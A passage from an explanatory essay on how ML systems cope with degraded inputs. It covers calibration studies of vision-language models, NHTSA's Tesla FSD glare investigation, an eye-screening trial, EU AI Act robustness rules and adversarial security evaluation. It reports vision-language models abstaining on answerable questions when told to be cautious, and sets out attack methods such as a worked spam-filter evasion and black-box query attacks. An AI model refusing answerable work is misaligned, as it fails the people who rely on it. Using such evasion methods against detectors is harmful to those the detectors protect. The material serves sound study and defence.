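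The second premise is true of only some corruptions. In benchmark tests, mild glass blur has caused large losses and heavy JPEG compression almost none, so a developer has to establish the premise separately for each system and each kind of corruption, rather than rely on a general finding that models are brittle.

### Leveson's objection

The fifth premise leaves out a step, because a component can make a mistake without causing an accident. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who works on the safety of software-controlled systems, argues that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Reliability is the probability that a component does what its specification requires, while safety is a property of the whole system, including its operators and surroundings, so nobody can tell whether a chemical plant is safe by examining one valve.

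One of Leveson's examples is the loss of the Mars Polar Lander in 1999. No data came back from the descent, but the most likely explanation is that the software shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. The landing legs produced brief false signals in the touchdown sensors as they unfolded, and the software treated these signals as a landing, as its specification required. The spacecraft crashed even though its legs and software had both worked and were each reliable in the engineer's sense.

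The example supports Leveson's point, but it also supports the argument about degraded inputs. The false signals were noise, and the correct answer ("still descending") had not changed, so they closely fit the definition of a corruption. A test that fed realistic noise from the legs into the software might well have exposed the problem. The noise was fatal because nothing else in the craft checked the software's conclusion before the engines stopped.

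That suggests a reply to the objection. A degraded input becomes a hazard when it can cause an error that no fallback will catch in time. For each encounter with a pedestrian, the chance of a dangerous miss due to degraded input is roughly

P(degraded input) × P(error | degraded input) × P(no fallback works | error, degraded input)

Corruption tests estimate the middle factor. If the last factor is close to zero, even a poor middle factor leads to little harm, so reliability is not necessary for safety. It isn't sufficient either, because the formula omits all the accidents that happen with clean inputs and correct answers. Making this reply means conceding Leveson's main point, since the last factor depends on the car, the driver and the road together, and no test of the detector alone can measure it.

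The last factor is also easy to underestimate, because the condition that defeats the detector may defeat the fallback too. A driver looking into a low sun has much the same problem as a camera pointing the same way. If the detector misses 10% of pedestrians in glare and the driver normally misses 1%, multiplying the two rates gives one miss in a thousand, but that figure is right only if the driver sees as well in glare as at other times. Radar is a better backup in glare because sunlight does not dazzle it, though it has other weaknesses.

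In the glare example, either way of being safe could reduce the 100 misses to 10. The developers could improve the detector until it misses only 1% of pedestrians in glare. Or they could leave the detector alone and add a glare alarm that goes off in 90% of glare encounters, early enough for the car to slow down or the driver to take over. The alarm achieves the same reduction if it is as likely to go off when the detector fails as when it works. However, if the alarm also goes off in 1% of clear encounters, it produces 990 false alarms and 900 justified ones. A driver who finds that more than half the warnings are pointless may stop reacting to them, which would make the fallback less effective than the developers calculated.

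### Confidence on damaged pictures

A fallback needs a trigger, and an obvious candidate is the model's own confidence. The system could hand over to a person whenever confidence drops below, say, 80%. This works only if confidence falls when image quality does.

In *Know What You do Not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) asked the vision-language models GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus questions about pictures damaged by random noise, defocus blur or JPEG compression at five severities, and had the models state in words how confident they were. Some questions were easy and others were chosen to be tricky. The researchers collected more than 3,700 answers and marked them by hand.

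To compare confidence with accuracy, they used the expected calibration error. The tester sorts the answers into groups by stated confidence and calculates

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m|/n) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

where B_m is a group of answers, |B_m| is the number of answers in it, n is the number of all answers, and acc and conf are the group's accuracy and average confidence in per cent. If a model says it is 90% sure of twenty answers and gets twelve of them right, the gap for that group is 30 points. A model whose confidence always matched its accuracy would score zero.

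On the easy questions, all three models' stated confidence exceeded their accuracy at every severity. As severity rose, accuracy fell slightly while confidence stayed fairly stable, so the calibration error grew, though only slightly for blur and compression. On the hard questions, it grew clearly for all three kinds of damage. GPT-4V correctly identified a tag on a sheep's ear with 95% confidence, but with mild noise added, it reported nothing unusual, also with 95% confidence. Claude 3 Opus did somewhat better with a photograph of a bridge in Kyoto. Its confidence fell as the blur increased, but never below 60%, even after it began placing the bridge at Lake Como in Italy.

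A rule that hands over control when confidence falls below 80% would not have caught the sheep. If a model always overstated its confidence by 20 points, an engineer could correct for this by raising the cutoff by 20 points. Confidence that stays level while accuracy falls is harder to correct for, because no cutoff separates the good pictures from the bad ones.

The models sometimes refused to answer questions about badly damaged pictures, which Borszukovszki and colleagues regard as desirable and counted as neither right nor wrong. Under defocus blur on the easy questions, GPT-4V refused much more often than the other two models and was also the best calibrated, so refusing probably helped it avoid bad guesses. Under noise, the three refused about equally often but differed in calibration, so refusals cannot fully explain the differences in calibration. Gemini also refused eight times because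 its safety filter apparently misclassified a distorted picture as explicit content, which prevented wrong answers only by accident.

The evidence is limited because there were only 36 easy questions and 29 hard ones, so one answer could move accuracy on a set by about three points, and the models are several generations old. Still, the results of Sui and colleagues for 13 other models are consistent with it. The increase in misalignment they measured implies that, when corruption turned a right answer into a wrong one, the wrong answer had an average score of at least 0.679. These models had therefore moved most of their confidence to a wrong option rather than guessing evenly among the options.

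If a model's own confidence is a poor trigger, an engineer might look instead at another component, such as the semantic segmentation model that many driving systems use to label every pixel of a picture as road, car, person and so on. Cheng and Li (2026), in *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation*, argue that one can't assume the camera is fine just because the labelled picture still looks sensible. They degraded street scenes from Cityscapes, a collection of labelled driving pictures, with motion blur, low light or a rectangle covering part of the view. They ran a segmentation model on the pictures, and separately gave the same pictures to vision-language models with prompts such as "Is it safe to proceed forward?"

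Cheng and Li measured three kinds of failure: mentioning objects that are not there, leaving out safety-critical ones such as pedestrians or traffic signs, and misjudging whether it is safe to go on. They conclude that severe failures occurred even when segmentation quality dropped only moderately, and that the correlation between segmentation quality and these failures was weak and inconsistent.

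"Moderate" describes only part of the paper's data. The segmentation score measures how well the predicted area for each class overlaps the true area, averaged over 19 classes, with a maximum of 100. It fell from 77 to 73, 48 and 26 at the three levels of low light. The segmentation still looks plausible at the mildest level, but an engineer watching the score would have noticed a problem at the other two. The average also hides differences between classes. If the classes are in the dataset's standard order, the score for road fell only from 98 to 82 at the worst level, while the score for people fell from 78 to 38. A segmentation that shows the road well but misses half the pedestrians might look sensible at a glance.

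For the safety question, Cheng and Li counted ambiguous or non-committal answers as failures. An answer that the picture was too dark to judge would have scored as badly as a recommendation to drive on. In a car whose fallback is to request human help when the model is uncertain, the first answer is far better, so some of the failures they report may be the behaviour a designer would want.

### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

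NHTSA's investigation of FSD, Tesla's driver-assistance system, is largely about the fourth premise, the missing warning. In March 2026 the regulator upgraded it from a preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis (EA26002), which Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* describes as a required step before a possible recall. NHTSA estimates that the investigation covers 3,203,754 vehicles, up from about 2.4 million at the preliminary stage. The nine crashes on its list caused one injury besides the pedestrian's death. The regulator is also looking at six more recent incidents that may be related.

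In October 2024, NHTSA described the problem as a failure "to react appropriately" to reduced visibility, which could cover a car that perceives its surroundings poorly in fog and hits something. By March 2026, it had narrowed the allegation to a failure to detect the reduced visibility and warn the driver adequately. The narrower allegation would not cover a car with poor perception if it detected the problem and warned the driver in time.

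That change makes sense for a system that relies on a human fallback. Tesla calls the current version "FSD (Supervised)", and a footnote on its website states that the driver must supervise actively and that the software does not make the car autonomous. But a supervising driver cannot see what the cameras see. NHTSA writes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they had to intervene. A warning also has to come early enough for the driver to act on it. At 100 km/h a car covers about 28 metres in a second, so an alert one second before impact leaves almost no time to respond. The regulator therefore asked Tesla how long the system takes to recognise that something is obscuring its view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after that it disengages.

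The fatal crash in Arizona in November 2023 shows how glare can affect both the software and the people around it. According to *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, a 71-year-old woman had got out of her car to help direct traffic after an earlier accident, while glare was affecting visibility. A Model Y with FSD engaged then hit her at high speed. Her daughter sued Tesla and the driver, and the parties settled in 2026 on undisclosed terms, so no court has ruled on the software's role.

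Tesla's response covers both ways to be safe. For the first, it said in April 2025 that a new technique, "direct photon-counting", eliminates camera degradation from glare. If so, glare would no longer corrupt these cars' inputs, but the claim, as NHTSA reports it, does not cover fog or dust. For the second, Tesla began work on an update to its degradation detection in June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Going by Tesla's own analysis, the update would probably not have affected most of the nine crashes. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

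Tesla has also made broader claims to the public, and NHTSA asked whether they are accurate. Tesla posted that FSD Supervised "can drive in whiteout conditions". Elon Musk, its chief executive, wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions" in reply to a post about trouble in fog, rain and direct sunlight. These claims are relevant to the last factor in the formula above, because a driver who believes them has less reason to watch the road when visibility drops.

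The regulator also asked about false alarms. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asked for the reasons and for any tests of the effect on drivers. It also asked what trade-offs Tesla had observed when it reduced unnecessary braking in poor visibility, including any rise in missed detections. These are the quantities in the glare-alarm example. Tesla may have had good grounds for a quieter alert if drivers were learning to ignore the old one, but outsiders can't check this. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), a letter about its first set of answers, Tesla asked the regulator to keep the marked material secret permanently, including its internal analysis of how effective FSD is. It argued that competitors could use the information and others could smear the brand with it.

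The case supports the fourth and fifth of the five premises most strongly, though both still depend on an allegation that Tesla's answers may rebut. It supports the second least. Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles do not show that FSD crashes more often in glare than in clear weather, because that comparison needs the distance driven in each. NHTSA asked for mileage by driving mode but not by visibility. It did ask how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, which amounts to a request for corruption test results. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented a uniform search for crashes with the system engaged, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

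Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 questions. These include the questions on detailed crash data, driver alerts, the "Radar Saves Us" document and the trade-offs from reducing false braking. NHTSA does not appear to have closed the case or sought a recall since then.

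### What it costs to turn an input away

A trial in Thailand shows what can happen when a system does recognise bad inputs. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, which doctors can often prevent if they find the damage early. In Thai clinics, nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to specialists, and the results could take weeks. Google had developed a model that could assess a photograph within minutes, and from late 2018 its researchers studied its use in 11 clinics. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede et al., 2020) reports the results.

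The model rejected photographs below a certain quality to reduce the chance of a wrong assessment. In the first six months, it rejected 21% of 1,838 photographs. Many clinics had no room that they could darken properly, so their photographs were less clear than the ones the developers had worked with. The study protocol required patients whose photographs were rejected to see a specialist elsewhere, which for many meant a long journey and time off work. Nurses spent time retaking photographs, and some were frustrated when the model rejected blurry ones that they could read themselves. Some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because they feared it would cause unnecessary hardship.

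This was good behaviour by the standard of the fourth premise, because the model detected degraded inputs and passed them to a person. But patients had to go to another hospital on another day to see that person, and some patients who receive such a referral will not go. If one of them has the disease, the rejection has contributed to a missed diagnosis, just as a wrong answer would have. A test of accuracy on accepted pictures would not include that patient.

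The size of this cost should affect how readily a system rejects inputs. If a wrong answer costs c_e and a rejection costs c_r, and the model has a probability p of being right, then rejecting is better when

(1 − p)·c_e > c_r

or when p is below 1 − c_r/c_e. If a wrong answer is 100 times as bad as a rejection, the system should reject anything it is less than 99% sure of. If the rejection sends a farmer on a day's journey and a wrong answer is only ten times as bad, the cutoff drops to 90%. Developers who set the cutoff in a laboratory may not know the second cost, and the same model might need different cutoffs in Bangkok and in a rural clinic. The rule also depends on p being accurate for degraded pictures, and the results on stated confidence suggest that it often isn't.

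An operator can prompt a vision-language model to be cautious, but this can also suppress correct answers. In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) asked three models the same questions about ordinary pictures, first directly and then with an instruction to abstain if the answer was uncertain or not visible. All three abstained more often with the instruction, including on questions about clearly visible objects that they had answered correctly without it. The size of the increase is unclear because the results table labels its figures as percentages but gives 0.32 for Qwen3-VL-8B on one test. The text calls the change substantial, so the figure is probably a fraction and means 32%.

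Gupta and Chakraborty tested whether the models had stopped using the picture by replacing it with a corrupted version and measuring how much the score of the answer's first word changed. The score still depended on the picture when the model abstained. When they suppressed the internal pattern associated with refusing, the models went back to answering. They conclude that the instruction changed which questions the models would answer but did not stop them from using the picture. However, they counted every question that a model answered by default and declined under the instruction, whether or not the default answer was right, so some of these abstentions may have prevented mistakes.

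## Where laws and standards place robustness

Neither the main US framework on AI risk nor the EU's AI law sets a numerical limit on how many wrong answers a system may give on blurred pictures, or on how many pictures it may reject. Both place robustness under a heading and let the developer decide how robust the system must be. The heading still affects who runs the tests, which certificate covers the results, and whether a good score on foggy pictures can count as evidence that the system resists attackers.

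### The NIST framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023), voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI, lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. It places robustness and accuracy under "valid and reliable", which it calls a necessary condition of trustworthiness and which its diagram shows as the base for the other characteristics. It places adversarial examples under "secure and resilient", along with data poisoning (tampering with a model's training data).

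The ISO/IEC definition of robustness covers only a system's level of performance. NIST adds that a robust system should also "minimize potential harms to people if it is operating in an unexpected setting", which brings part of safety into the definition. A car that slows to a crawl when mud covers its camera lens meets NIST's addition but not the ISO/IEC definition, because it has not maintained its level of performance.

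The same car also fits NIST's description of resilience, which includes the ability to "degrade safely and gracefully when this is necessary" after an unexpected event, whether or not anyone caused the event on purpose. NIST's two headings therefore do not divide neatly by intent. Adversarial examples fall under security, but accidents can fall under either heading, and NIST writes that resilience "relates to robustness".

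NIST's advice on measuring accuracy is that test sets should represent the conditions of expected use, and that developers may break the results down by segment. A breakdown by visibility would expose a detector that does badly only in glare. But NIST leaves the choice of metrics and "precise threshold values" to human judgement. It also describes robustness as a goal that extends to unanticipated uses, and developers can't assemble a test set for those. NIST is revising the framework, so this guidance may change.

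### From one heading to two paragraphs

The EU first placed accidental corruption, such as a muddy camera lens, and deliberate attacks, such as a jacket printed with a pattern that fools a detector, under the same heading. In 2019, an expert group appointed by the European Commission, the EU's executive, published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. One of the requirements was "technical robustness and safety", which included resilience to attack, as Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) explain in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*.

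The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, separates them. Its Article 15 is about high-risk systems. These are either safety components of products that already need an outside assessment under EU law, such as many medical devices, or systems for uses on a list, which includes some kinds of biometric identification. The official wording, which the European Commission's *Article 15* reproduces, first requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and then treats robustness and cybersecurity in turn:

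- Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies", whether these occur inside the system or in its surroundings.
- Paragraph 5 requires resilience against "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" through the system's vulnerabilities. Its list of attacks includes adversarial examples, which it describes as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

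The jacket clearly belongs under paragraph 5. The mud belongs under paragraph 4 as an external fault, in the technical sense used by Avižienis and colleagues. People in long capes are harder to place because nothing is wrong with them or the camera. They might count as an "inconsistency" between the training pictures and the street. Article 10 of the Act, on data, covers them more directly because it requires training data to suit the place where the system will operate.

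### What Nolte and colleagues found

Nolte and colleagues interpret the two paragraphs as divided by intent. In their reading, paragraph 4 covers what machine-learning researchers call non-adversarial robustness, and paragraph 5 covers adversarial robustness. Researchers often call both "robustness", so an engineer who searches for papers on the Act's robustness requirement will find many that are about its cybersecurity requirement instead.

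They also identify a conflict with another EU law, the Cybersecurity Act of 2019. It defines cybersecurity as protection against cyber threats, which include any circumstance, event or action that might damage or disrupt a system, whether or not anyone intends it. A power surge that garbles a sensor's output is therefore a cyber threat under the Cybersecurity Act, but a matter of robustness under Article 15 of the AI Act, because no third party tried to interfere with the system. The AI Act accepts certificates issued under the Cybersecurity Act as evidence for the cybersecurity part of Article 15, so a certificate might cover some accidents that the AI Act treats as matters of robustness.

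The required level of protection is also a problem. Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, while paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible", and these can lead to very different products. Suppose the maker of an eye-screening model wants fewer mistakes on blurred photographs. It could add a filter that rejects the worst ones, supply clinics with a better camera, or have a specialist check every result. Under paragraph 1, the maker can stop once the remaining risk is acceptable for the model's purpose. Paragraph 4, taken literally, would require the specialist to check every result, which would leave little reason to use the model.

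Presumably no court would go that far. A workable reading is that paragraph 1 sets the level and paragraph 4 requires the provider to take every reasonable step towards it. In its non-binding summary of the article, the Commission drops the phrase and says only that systems "should be resilient". Still, the text gives a provider no way to know when it has done enough. Paragraph 5 is more explicit, requiring security solutions to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", but paragraph 4 has no such limit. Read literally, the Act is stricter about measures against accidental corruption than about those against attackers, which is odd, because a tailored change can do far more damage than a random one of the same size.

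The most important of these points for corruption testing is that Article 15 imposes duties on systems, whereas researchers mostly test models. A system includes the model, the sensors, the software that acts on the model's output, and any backup. Paragraph 4 states that providers may achieve robustness through redundancy, including "backup or fail-safe plans". A system with a mediocre detector could therefore comply if it also had a second sensor and a reliable alarm, while an excellent detector without any backup might not be enough. A provider would need the result of a benchmark such as ImageNet-C, but could not prove compliance with that result alone.

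### Should the law divide by intent?

Accidents and adversaries need different tests, which is a good reason to cover them separately. How often fog occurs does not depend on how well a detector handles it, so a developer can estimate its frequency and weight the results accordingly. The printed jacket has no fixed frequency, because more people will wear one if it works. If a single paragraph covered both, a provider could present good results in fog as evidence of general resilience, and an inspector without technical training might accept that.

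Separating robustness from cybersecurity also lets the AI Act rely on existing security law. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital components. Under a rule the EU added in 2026, high-risk AI systems that meet certain conditions under that law count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. There is no equivalent rule for robustness. If Article 15 had combined the two requirements, it would have been harder to tell how much of the combined requirement a security certificate satisfied.

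The harm, however, does not depend on anyone's intent. A person on a crossing is in the same danger whether low sun or a printed pattern makes the detector miss them, and a second sensor may help in both cases. A manufacturer that assigns paragraph 4 to its quality department and paragraph 5 to its security department could end up with two fallbacks that nobody has tested together.

Intent is also an imperfect guide to which test a developer needs. A vandal who smears mud on a lens is an unauthorised third party trying to impair the system, so this case arguably falls under paragraph 5, while mud from a passing lorry falls under paragraph 4. Yet the two pictures could be identical, and one corruption test would cover both. A different kind of test is needed when the change is tailored to the system, whoever is responsible for it.

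The people now writing standards for the Act have also had trouble with this. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft cybersecurity standard numbered prEN 18282, defines an adversarial example as an input with a small perturbation that results in "significantly different and unwanted behaviour". The definition does not mention an attacker or intent, so mild glass blur that changes a vision-language model's answer would satisfy it. The conspicuous printed jacket might not, because the change is not small. The draft does include intent in its definition of an attack, and its separate term "model evasion" would cover the jacket.

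The wording of paragraph 5 also leaves a gap. An employee authorised to use a system who deliberately feeds it misleading inputs is not an unauthorised third party, and the inputs are not errors in the ordinary sense. Other parts of the Act cover some of these cases by requiring providers to consider foreseeable misuse when they assess risks.

The division seems useful for choosing tests but not for designing the rest of the product. A car needs a safe way to stop when its camera is unreliable, and it often won't be able to detect the cause.

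### What applies now, and to whom

Article 15 is law, but no provider has to comply with it yet. Most of the AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, had entered into force and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. It left the wording of Article 15 unchanged. The dates differ by type of system:

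| Type of system | When Article 15 applies |
|---|---|
| Uses on the Act's list, such as some biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety components of machinery | Not directly; the Commission must add matching requirements to machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028 |
| Safety components of cars and aircraft | Not directly; the laws for each sector will add matching requirements "in due course" |

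A pedestrian detector in a car is in the last row, so Article 15 will probably never apply to it directly, and its maker will have to check the EU's vehicle rules instead. An eye-screening model like the one in the Thai clinics would be in the second row if its maker sold it in the EU as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. Even then, the Commission may limit how Article 15 applies where the legislation for that product already gives equal or better protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases.

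Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit, later units of the same type and model are exempt too. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. An eye-screening model first sold in July 2028 could therefore stay on sale without meeting Article 15, however badly it handled blurred photographs, though medical-device law would still apply. If retraining the model to cope with blur counted as a significant change, the retrained model would have to meet the full obligations, which would give the maker some reason not to retrain it.

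The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025. For models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, Article 55 requires adversarial testing and adequate cybersecurity, but it sets no equivalent requirement for degraded inputs. The Act's robustness requirement for high-risk systems does not yet apply.

### The standards that are supposed to fill in the details

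Article 15 is short because the EU expects technical standards to supply the detail. The European Commission has requested standards in ten areas, with robustness and cybersecurity listed separately, from two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. When a standard is finished, the Commission checks it against the Act and can publish a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*. After that, a provider that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities have to prove that its system does not comply. Without a standard, providers have to work out for themselves what "as resilient as possible" means and defend their answer.

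CEN and CENELEC missed a first deadline for these standards in April 2025 and an extended one in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026. The delay is one reason the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems. In October 2025 the two bodies adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an "exceptional package of measures", including a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They aimed to have the standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026. By 21 October, only the one on quality management had been published.

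The cybersecurity standard is further along than the one on robustness. The draft went out for enquiry on 7 May 2026, according to its catalogue entry (iTeh Standards, *prEN 18282*, 2026). At this stage national standards bodies can comment, and the text may still change. The draft covers five kinds of threat: data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. It sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each one. It also has a chapter on testing, with clauses on how much the tester should assume the attacker knows and on red-team testing, in which people play the attacker.

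CEN-CENELEC write in the draft's introduction that no one can eliminate all cybersecurity risks, and that the aim is an "appropriate level" of security and resilience. A provider that cannot reasonably use a given technique may use another if it justifies the choice in its technical documentation. The drafters have thus settled on a proportionate level of security for paragraph 5. The robustness standard will have to reconcile proportionality with the stricter wording of paragraph 4.

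Even finding the robustness standard in the prEN 18229 series is difficult, because catalogues are inconsistent about its number. AESIA's *Robustness guideline*, non-binding advice from Spain's AI supervisory agency, refers readers to Part 2, "Accuracy and Robustness". DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a catalogue entry from the German standards body, also gives Part 2 that title, but its abstract describes a document about transparency. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (July 2026), Luxembourg's listing, gives Part 1 as logging, Part 2 as transparency and Part 3 as human oversight, and does not list robustness.

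Newer DIN entries list Part 4 as accuracy and Part 5 as robustness. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, from an EU-funded programme that supports standards experts, also lists Part 4 as accuracy. Both DIN projects began on 4 August 2026. The committee seems to have split the old Part 2 and renumbered the series, while DIN's title for Part 2 and the Spanish guide kept the old arrangement. If so, the robustness standard is prEN 18229-5, and anyone who orders Part 2 from DIN because of its title will probably receive a text about transparency.

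DIN lists no draft of Part 5. The August date may only mark the renumbering, since work on the subject had started under the old number. Even so, without a public draft in the autumn, the standard is unlikely to be available by the end of the year. For a while, providers may have an official method for dealing with deliberate attacks but none for accidental corruption of inputs.

### Numbers and named tests

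Neither NIST's framework nor Article 15 sets a numerical threshold for robustness or names a corruption test such as ImageNet-C. Article 15 requires providers to declare a system's accuracy and the metrics they used. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to also state the level of robustness against which the provider tested the system, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect that level. A hospital might learn from the instructions, for example, that a model's accuracy falls on blurred photographs. But the provider chooses the test, so two declared levels may not be comparable. Article 15 also instructs the Commission to "encourage, as appropriate" the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but sets no deadline.

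The draft cybersecurity standard is meant to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate, and its contents include a clause on acceptance criteria. That clause shares one page with two other clauses on testing and the start of the next chapter, so there is little room for figures for different kinds of system. The criteria concern attacks in any case. Internationally, the third part of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, also a draft, provides a methodology for statistical methods, which explore a network's behaviour over a wide range of inputs. Corruption tests are statistical in this broad sense because they sample damaged inputs and count the mistakes.

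*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that robustness is not a fixed property of a system. A claim about it has to specify which aspect of performance should stay stable, which disturbances the system must withstand, and where it operates. To take an invented example, a complete requirement for an eye-screening model might be that the share of diseased eyes it detects falls by no more than three percentage points under defocus blur up to a stated severity, on photographs taken in clinics without a darkened room. That requirement would not suit a system that sorts job applications, where the relevant damage might be a badly scanned CV.

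This makes a single threshold for all high-risk systems implausible. The planned European standards are horizontal, meaning they apply across sectors. The Commission's request recognised that providers need a range of technical options to suit a system's purpose. *Lost in Vagueness* says the planned standards did not yet offer that much detail, and proposes adding layers of standards that take context into account.

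Naming one official corruption test would make results comparable, but it would also give developers a reason to train on that test's corruptions, which Hendrycks and Dietterich warned against. It might be better for a horizontal standard to require each provider to list the degraded conditions it expects, justify any omissions, and report the error rate for each condition separately. Sector standards could then set limits on those error rates, because the people who write them are more likely to know how much harm a missed diagnosis does and how far a patient has to travel for a second photograph.

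## What security evaluation asks, and where corruption testing fits

A list of a detector's error rates under different degraded conditions lets a safety engineer weigh how often the detector fails in fog against how often fog occurs. An attacker can use the same list to pick the worst condition, or look for something worse that isn't listed. Security evaluation tests a system against a written description of such an attacker.

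### Describing the adversary

Security researchers call a description of the adversary's goal, knowledge and powers a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences against adversarial examples, treats the threat model as part of the defence, because nobody can test a claim of security without one. If a manufacturer says only that its pedestrian detector resists attack, a critic can refute the claim by putting a bag over the camera, and the manufacturer can reply that the claim didn't cover that kind of attack.

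A security evaluation starts with the attacker's goal. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's current taxonomy of attacks, sorts goals by what the attacker wants to damage. An attack on integrity makes the system give wrong outputs that suit the attacker, as when a printed jacket hides its wearer from a detector. An attack on availability keeps people from using the system, as when someone halts a delivery cart with a sticker. An attack on privacy extracts information, such as the data used to train the model. A test that counts missed pedestrians covers part of integrity but does not cover availability or privacy.

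The adversary may know everything about the model, including its weights (a white-box attack), or almost nothing (a black-box attack), or something in between. Black-box attackers can often send the model inputs and see its answers, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 of these queries to fool an image classifier or similar model. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to assume that the adversary knows how the defence works. This is an old rule in cryptography, where the method is public and only the key is secret. It is reasonable to rely on a secret key because its owner can replace it if it leaks, whereas a manufacturer can't easily replace the design of every detector it has sold.

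An adversary's powers are what they can change and by how much. One attacker might edit the pixels directly, another might only put objects in the street, and a third might tamper with the training pictures months before anyone uses the model. The threat model has to limit these powers, because an adversary who could do anything would alter the model's weights or replace the picture with a different one, and no defence against adversarial examples could stop that.

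A corruption test doesn't specify an attacker's goal or knowledge, because corruptions such as fog involve no attacker. Its list of corruptions and their severities corresponds to the attacker's powers in a security evaluation. NIST's taxonomy separates security from corruption robustness by excluding failures that arise without an adversary, such as plain inaccuracy.

### A spam filter under attack

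Biggio, Fumera and Roli turned this kind of description into a test procedure in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017; first published in a journal in 2014). The tester defines the attack scenario, works out how the attack would change the data, builds training and test sets that contain those changes, and measures performance on them. Ordinary testing skips the middle steps because it assumes that future data will resemble the data already collected. Spammers break that assumption by changing their messages in response to the filter.

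One of their examples is a spam filter that gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a message, and blocks the message if the total is positive. The adversary wants to get as much spam as possible past the filter, knows all the weights, and may insert or disguise a limited number of words in each message. Suppose a message contains "prize" (2.0), "claim" (1.5) and "free" (0.5), and the filter subtracts a constant 1.0. The total is 3.0, so the filter blocks the message. Disguising "prize" lowers the total to 1.0, and inserting "meeting", which has a weight of −1.8, lowers it to −0.8, so the message gets through after two changes. Two random changes would usually have involved words that have little effect on the total.

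The worst permitted message is easy to find for this filter. The adversary takes the words in order of the size of their weights and changes each one that helps, until it reaches the limit. Biggio and colleagues applied this attack to eight filters, built with two learning methods and vocabularies of 1,000 to 20,000 words. They trained each filter on 10,000 emails, tested it on the next 10,000, and scored it by how much spam it caught while wrongly blocking no more than 10% of legitimate mail.

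Without an attack, the eight filters performed so similarly that a designer could have chosen any of them. Every filter's score fell as the adversary was allowed to change more words per message. The scores reached zero, meaning that all the spam got through, at between 30 and 50 words.

A security evaluation curve plots performance against the strength of the attack. It resembles a plot of accuracy against the severity of a corruption, except that at every point the tester has searched for the most damaging input allowed. The curve is more useful than any single point on it because the tester rarely knows exactly how strong the real adversary will be. A spammer who has to change 40 words may end up with a message that no longer sells anything, so a designer might reasonably care most about performance under weaker attacks.

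### The worst input within a limit

For pictures, researchers usually express the adversary's power as a distance. Using the notation of the earlier formula for corruption robustness, the adversarial robustness of a classifier f is

E_{(x,y)∼D} [ min_{x′ : d(x,x′) ≤ ε} 1{ f(x′) = y } ]

Here x′ is an altered version of the picture x, d measures how far apart the two are, and ε is the largest distance allowed. The term 1{ f(x′) = y } equals 1 if the classifier gives the correct label y and 0 otherwise. The minimum is 1 only if the classifier is right on every permitted version of the picture, so the whole expression is the share of pictures for which that holds. A common choice of d is the largest change to any single pixel value. Carlini and colleagues write the definition with the penalty L that training is meant to reduce, so the adversary looks for the largest penalty, E[ max L(f(x′),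 y) ]. They also give an alternative with no distance limit, which measures the average distance an adversary needs to cause a mistake.

The formula uses a minimum over a region instead of corruption robustness's average over a list, which makes it much harder to compute. A tester can estimate an average from a few hundred samples. Finding the minimum by brute force for a picture with 150,000 pixel values would mean trying 2^150,000 versions, even if each value could only move up or down by exactly ε, so testers search instead. The strongest attacks use much the same calculation as training, but they change the pixels instead of the weights, and they increase the penalty over hundreds or thousands of small steps.

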